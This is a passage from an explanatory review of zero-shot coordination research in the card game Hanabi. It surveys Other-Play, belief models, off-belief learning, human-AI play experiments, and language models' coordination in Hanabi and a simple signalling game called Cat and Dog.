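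SAD also runs on a single machine with two graphics processors. Its authors published the code and the trained agents, so other researchers could test how those agents played together.

### Other-Play

SAD does not discourage arbitrary codes. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tried to remove one large source of them, and explained the idea with a game about levers.

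Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they choose the same lever, and a match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. The nine 1-point levers are indistinguishable, so two players who each pick one of them match only one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the best choice because it is the only one both players can single out. Agents that train together don't learn this, because they can settle on one of the 1-point levers and match every time.

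Other-Play builds the stranger's point of view into training. It uses symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave it unchanged, such as shuffling the nine identical levers. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-Play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling, and E is the average over all symmetries. If both players' policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner pulls lever 3 only one time in nine. If it is "pull the 0.9 lever", the relabelling changes nothing and the players always match.

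In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. For every game, the training program reshuffles the colours that each player sees. If a team starts using red hints to mean "play your newest card", the partner is equally likely to see the sender's red as any of the five colours, so the partner recognises the signal only one time in five and the team no longer benefits from the code. The hint still carries its grounded information, because the shuffle changes a player's view of the cards, stacks and hints together.

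Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers who cannot consult each other both use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another learning method, and no other stable arrangement gives a higher score. The proof assumes that the designers have no shared reason to prefer one labelling over another. People often do have such a reason, as when two friends who lose each other in New York both head for the same landmark. Other-Play cannot use that kind of common background.

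To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents of each type, using four network designs. Muglich, Zintgraf, Whiteson and colleagues later took 13 of the published SAD agents, trained 12 new agents with Other-Play, and repeated the measurements on both groups (*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, 2022). All scores are for two-player games.

| Training method | Self-play, 2020 | Cross-play, 2020 | Self-play, 2022 | Cross-play, 2022 |
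|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 23.97 | 6.26 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 23.1 | 16.88 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | not tested | not tested |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | not tested | not tested |

In the 2022 figures, SAD agents lost about three quarters of their score when paired with agents from other training runs. Other-Play agents lost a little over a quarter, and their self-play score was less than a point below SAD's. SAD's cross-play score was lower in 2020, probably because those agents had a mix of network designs, while the agents in each 2022 group differed only in their random seeds.

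The card prediction task alone raised cross-play scores from 2.52 to 17.65, more than Other-Play alone did. Hu and colleagues think the task pushes agents to rely on grounded information and on predictions they are confident about. Arbitrary colour codes were thus a major cause of failure between agents that had not trained together, but not the only one.

Other-Play also changed the agents' codes. In one SAD pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play eliminated clashes of this kind. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and that the partner often plays the card safely without knowing its colour.

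But Other-Play can still produce an arbitrary code if the code treats all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change this rule, and a partner that doesn't use it will misread every colour hint. The method also requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but much harder in settings where the symmetries are less obvious.

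Both sets of cross-play scores come from agents that ran essentially the same code, while real strangers would write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by varying the details of an Other-Play program for Yokai, another cooperative game. Among the 11 versions that played competently, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This supports the usual practice of testing agents that share the same code, though only for one game and one method, and a single research team produced all the versions.

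Other-Play's scores are now far from the best. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used a standard learning method that makes no use of symmetries. The method gives agents a bonus for varying their choices during training, and the researchers made this bonus larger than usual. Two-player agents trained with a small bonus averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. A bonus five times as large raised the cross-play average to 24.45 and left the self-play average almost unchanged at 24.48. The larger bonus steers separate runs towards the same conventions, and after training the agents always take their most probable action. Much of the incompatibility in the early results may therefore have come from an ordinary training setting. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make the runs agree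 also stopped the agents from learning to play well.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Yokai Learning Environment* that near-perfect cross-play has limited Hanabi's value for tracking progress. That conclusion applies to cross-play between agents trained by the same method. The original ad hoc challenge was to build an agent that watches ten games and adjusts to the conventions it observes, and neither SAD nor Other-Play addresses this. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) returned to that problem in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, arguing that coordination at first meeting may be impossible in complex tasks and that agents also need to adapt to a partner after a few games.

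## Playing with unfamiliar agents, people and language models

BAD can interpret a partner's move only because it knows the partner's policy. In 2022 Whiteson returned to Hanabi with Muglich, Foerster and two other Oxford researchers to try to remove that requirement. They trained a program on games played by several policies, then tested whether it could predict hidden cards in games played by a policy that was not in its training data.

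### Beliefs about an unseen partner

Their belief model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. It takes one player's record of the game so far and predicts that player's own cards one at a time. It learns from many recorded games which cards tend to go with which moves.

The researchers used the same 13 SAD and 12 Other-Play policies as in their cross-play measurements. For each group, they trained eight belief models on games played by a single policy, six on games played by six policies, and six on games played by 12. They tested the models on games played by policies outside the training set. Models trained on several policies predicted the cards almost as well as a model trained on the test policy itself. For the models trained on 12 policies, the SAD result is clearer, because training on all 12 Other-Play policies left none unseen for testing.

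With SAD, a belief model made better predictions when the test policy played well with one of the training policies. This link was stronger for predicting whether a card was playable or safe to discard than for predicting the exact card. SAD's conventions therefore seem to signal what a partner should do with a card, while Other-Play's convey more about which card it is.

To test whether better predictions led to better play, Muglich and colleagues trained a new agent, with or without information from the belief model, to score well with six policies from a group. They also tried adding search, in which the agent sampled possible hands from the belief model before each move and played out every legal move 200 times with partners drawn from the six. The scores below come from games with the policies left out of training.

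| Agent | With SAD policies | With Other-Play policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair from the group | 6.26 | 16.88 |
| New agent, no belief model | 10.29 | 17.49 |
| New agent with belief model | 12.36 | 18.30 |
| New agent with belief model and search | 12.47 | 18.41 |

About two thirds of the improvement with SAD policies came from training with six partners instead of one. The belief model added another two points, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With Other-Play policies it added 0.8 points, a less certain gain (p ≈ 0.06). Search added almost nothing once the agent had the belief model. A belief model trained only on SAD games also helped with Other-Play partners, raising the score from 17.49 to 18.11, or to 18.99 with search.

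The agent got only about half the available points with unseen SAD partners, even though the belief model could predict cards in their games almost as well as a specialist. One likely reason is that a better belief model can help the agent understand its partner's hints, but the partner still interprets the agent's moves by its own conventions.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts with an agent that reads no codes, rather than one that learns to read many. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) explain in *The Convention Gap* that the agent interprets past actions as if some fixed policy had chosen them, while assuming that future play will follow the policy it is now learning. At level 1, the fixed policy picks legal moves at random.

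In the earlier four-card example, a random player is equally likely to hint red whether the partner's newest card is A, B, C or D. Each card therefore keeps its probability of 1/4 after a red hint, and the inference that BAD relies on is no longer possible. The hint conveys almost only grounded information, plus a little extra because the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand. The agent can still communicate through hints whose grounded information is enough to act on, such as pointing out a 1 at the start of the game.

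Level 2 interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them. A level-1 agent has reason to hint at cards its partner can use, so at level 2 a hint can suggest that a card is playable even when the rules don't establish it. Each further level builds on the one below in the same way. The agents use conventions again, but these develop from a starting point that every designer shares, so they depend less on chance events in a training run.

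The method has a drawback when partners could learn from each other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that an off-belief agent would ignore any convention it had worked out with its partner during play, because it keeps interpreting the partner's past actions as if they came from the fixed policy.

### Games with people

A common way to build an agent for human partners is to train a network to imitate human players, then train a second agent to score well with that network. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that the first network often plays worse than the people it imitates, and that the second agent may learn odd moves that work with the network but confuse a person.

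Their own agent, piKL3, uses about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena and stays close to human play at every stage:

1. A search program looks for better moves than the human copy makes, without straying far from it. Varying how far it may stray produces models of players with different levels of skill.
2. A new agent trains with these models and pays a penalty for moves that people rarely make.
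3. During real games, the agent searches again to avoid serious mistakes in positions it has not met before.

The search gives each action a a probability proportional to

π(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

where π(a) is the probability under the policy it should stay close to, Q(a) is the score the search expects, and λ sets the balance. Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, but the search expects the rarer move to earn one more point. With λ at 2, the rarer move gets a probability of 29%. With λ at 0.5, it gets 65%.

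The researchers recruited 56 testers of varying skill. Each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a baseline agent built in the usual way. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The testers met their partners in random order under random usernames, and the agents paused before each move to disguise that they were machines. A game scored zero if the players lost all three lives.

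| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents outscored the human experts overall, but each average has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the lead is uncertain. The scores are more informative when split by skill. Two experts playing together averaged 23.14, well above the experts' averages with either agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts have converged on a few well-known sets of conventions, which they recognise in each other's play. Many experts also play mostly with people they know. Their conventions help little with a beginner who hasn't learned them, whereas the agents had trained on a broad mix of players.

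In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points and got perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the baseline. Neither difference is conclusive (p = 0.097 for the average and 0.058 for perfect games).

### Stand-ins for human partners

Experiments like these are expensive and hard to repeat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* instead provides test partners that imitate people. It draws on more than 147,000 games from the website hanab.live and releases 3,079 of them, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. Four human-like agents were trained on the full collection, first by copying human play and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the copied play. Entrants can train on the released games, then play 1,000 test games with these agents over the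 internet, but they can't train against the agents because they never receive copies of them.

Agents trained only by copying were fragile. Three-player teams of them scored zero in roughly two thirds to three quarters of games, compared with less than 1% after the second stage. The finished two-player agents still predicted a person's actual move 63% of the time.

These are the main baseline scores with the human-like partners:

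| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Agent trained with a copy of human play | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Copy improved by reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a guide to the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the guide | 5.43 | 14.38 |
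| Copy of human play alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning came first in two-player games without using any human data. It scored 21.04, less than two points below the 22.76 that the human-like agents averaged with each other. The agent trained with a copy of human play was limited by its small sample, since the same method reached 22.59 when its copy came from the full collection. Other-Play's median was 19, about five points above its mean, so it usually played well but sometimes failed completely. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games per setting.

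The ranking depends on which people the test partners imitate. All the hanab.live games follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that players learn and combine. Hu and colleagues tested agents with a partner that imitates BoardGameArena players. They report that methods that use no human data, including off-belief learning, scored around 16, while piKL3 and their baseline scored around 23. The challenge's creators leave direct games between their human-like agents and real people to future work.

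### What people do with a hint

Scores don't show where people's conventions differ from a machine's, so Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari measured how much better players do than the literal content of their hints would allow. They calculated the chance that each card a person or agent played would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the share of plays that actually failed.

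In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the literal calculation predicted that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. Playing the card that looked safest by that calculation would have failed 15.6% of the time, so people did better by taking what looked like greater risks. The gap for off-belief agents rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. A positive gap means that partners' choices carried extra information, but it does not prove theory of mind, because a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap.

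In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) traced the difference between people and off-belief agents mainly to indirect hints, in which a hint about one card leads a player to play another. The finesse uses a hint in a similar way. Plays that immediately followed a colour hint to a different card made up 2.64% of human plays but 0.28% of the level-5 agent's. The gap on these plays was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for the agent.

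The level-5 agent still scored higher than people, averaging 24.16 points compared with 18.52 in the human games. The hanab.live community teaches its conventions, so the comparison applies to trained players, not people in general.

### Language models at the Hanabi table

Language models can play Hanabi from a written description of the game, without being trained on it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them, mostly models from the first half of 2025 such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini. Each model played with copies of itself, in ten games at each team size from two to five.

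The researchers varied how much help the prompt gave. The shortest prompt described the current state of the game and what hints had directly revealed. A fuller one listed the possible identities of every card, gave strategy advice and told the model to calculate probabilities step by step. In a third version, models had to track what everyone knew in notes carried from turn to turn.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, generally scored above 13 points, while the others generally scored below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18. With the fuller prompt, Grok 3 Mini reached 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games. When the models relied on their own notes instead of the supplied deductions, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini fell by about 3.7 each. So part of the shortfall came from difficulty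 keeping track of the game rather than from misjudging a partner.

Ramesh and colleagues also put one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. Using their own notes, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok 3 Mini alone averaged 14.9. The mixed teams scored between the two, about 1.7 points above o4-mini alone. Bard and colleagues, by contrast, saw scores collapse when they mixed separately trained agents. The mixed-team result for language models comes from only one pair of models, however.

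### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues used much smaller games to isolate the moment when two strangers need a convention. In Cat and Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game for 1 point, remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or signal without penalty by turning a light on or leaving it off. Bob then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5. They share all points.

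If both players know that "on" means cat, they get 10 points every time. But strangers have no reason to prefer that code to one where "on" means dog, so Bob has a 50% chance of guessing right and scores zero on average. Removing the wall lets him see the animal and guarantees 5 points (−5 + 10), so it is the best choice for strangers.

Many models chose the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked with a copy of itself. In one game, it did so even though it had recognised in its written reasoning that nothing favoured either code. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points with a copy of itself. It often turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

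GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall in only 5% of games, down from about 75%, and as Alice it now always turned the light on.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed it in none of its trials at low reasoning effort but in 74% at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 6% and 11%.

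Hayler and colleagues also tried a simplified Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. A common mismatch involved the "Good Touch Principle", under which players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play. The player receiving a hint assumed this rule, but the player giving it did not.

### A shared written principle

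As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same short text. It tells agents to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. Other-Play builds a similar rule into training, whereas this method only requires designers to agree on the text. With the text, four models from different companies scored exactly 5 points in every pairing in Cat and Dog, though each pairing played only five games.

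The same text made agents too cautious when they had time to develop a convention. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points when it played with a copy of itself without the text. With the text, the average fell to 50, because the agents gave up points to take the safe option in every round. The text did not improve scores in the simplified Hanabi either.

The two language-model studies conflict less than their main results suggest. In Cat and Dog, the light has no grounded meaning, so a mismatched code ruins the only guess. A Hanabi hint, though, always carries some grounded information, which is enough for a team to score many points. Ramesh and colleagues also gave all players the same detailed instructions, which may have steered them towards similar play. They let teams keep their points after losing the last life. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points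 with a copy of itself in their two-player games, but no more than 9.91 with the human-like partners, where a failed game counted as zero.

Hayler and colleagues mainly tested models from late 2025, with a few from 2026, so the lower scores in their games cannot be due to older models. Neither study included the strongest models available by December 2026.
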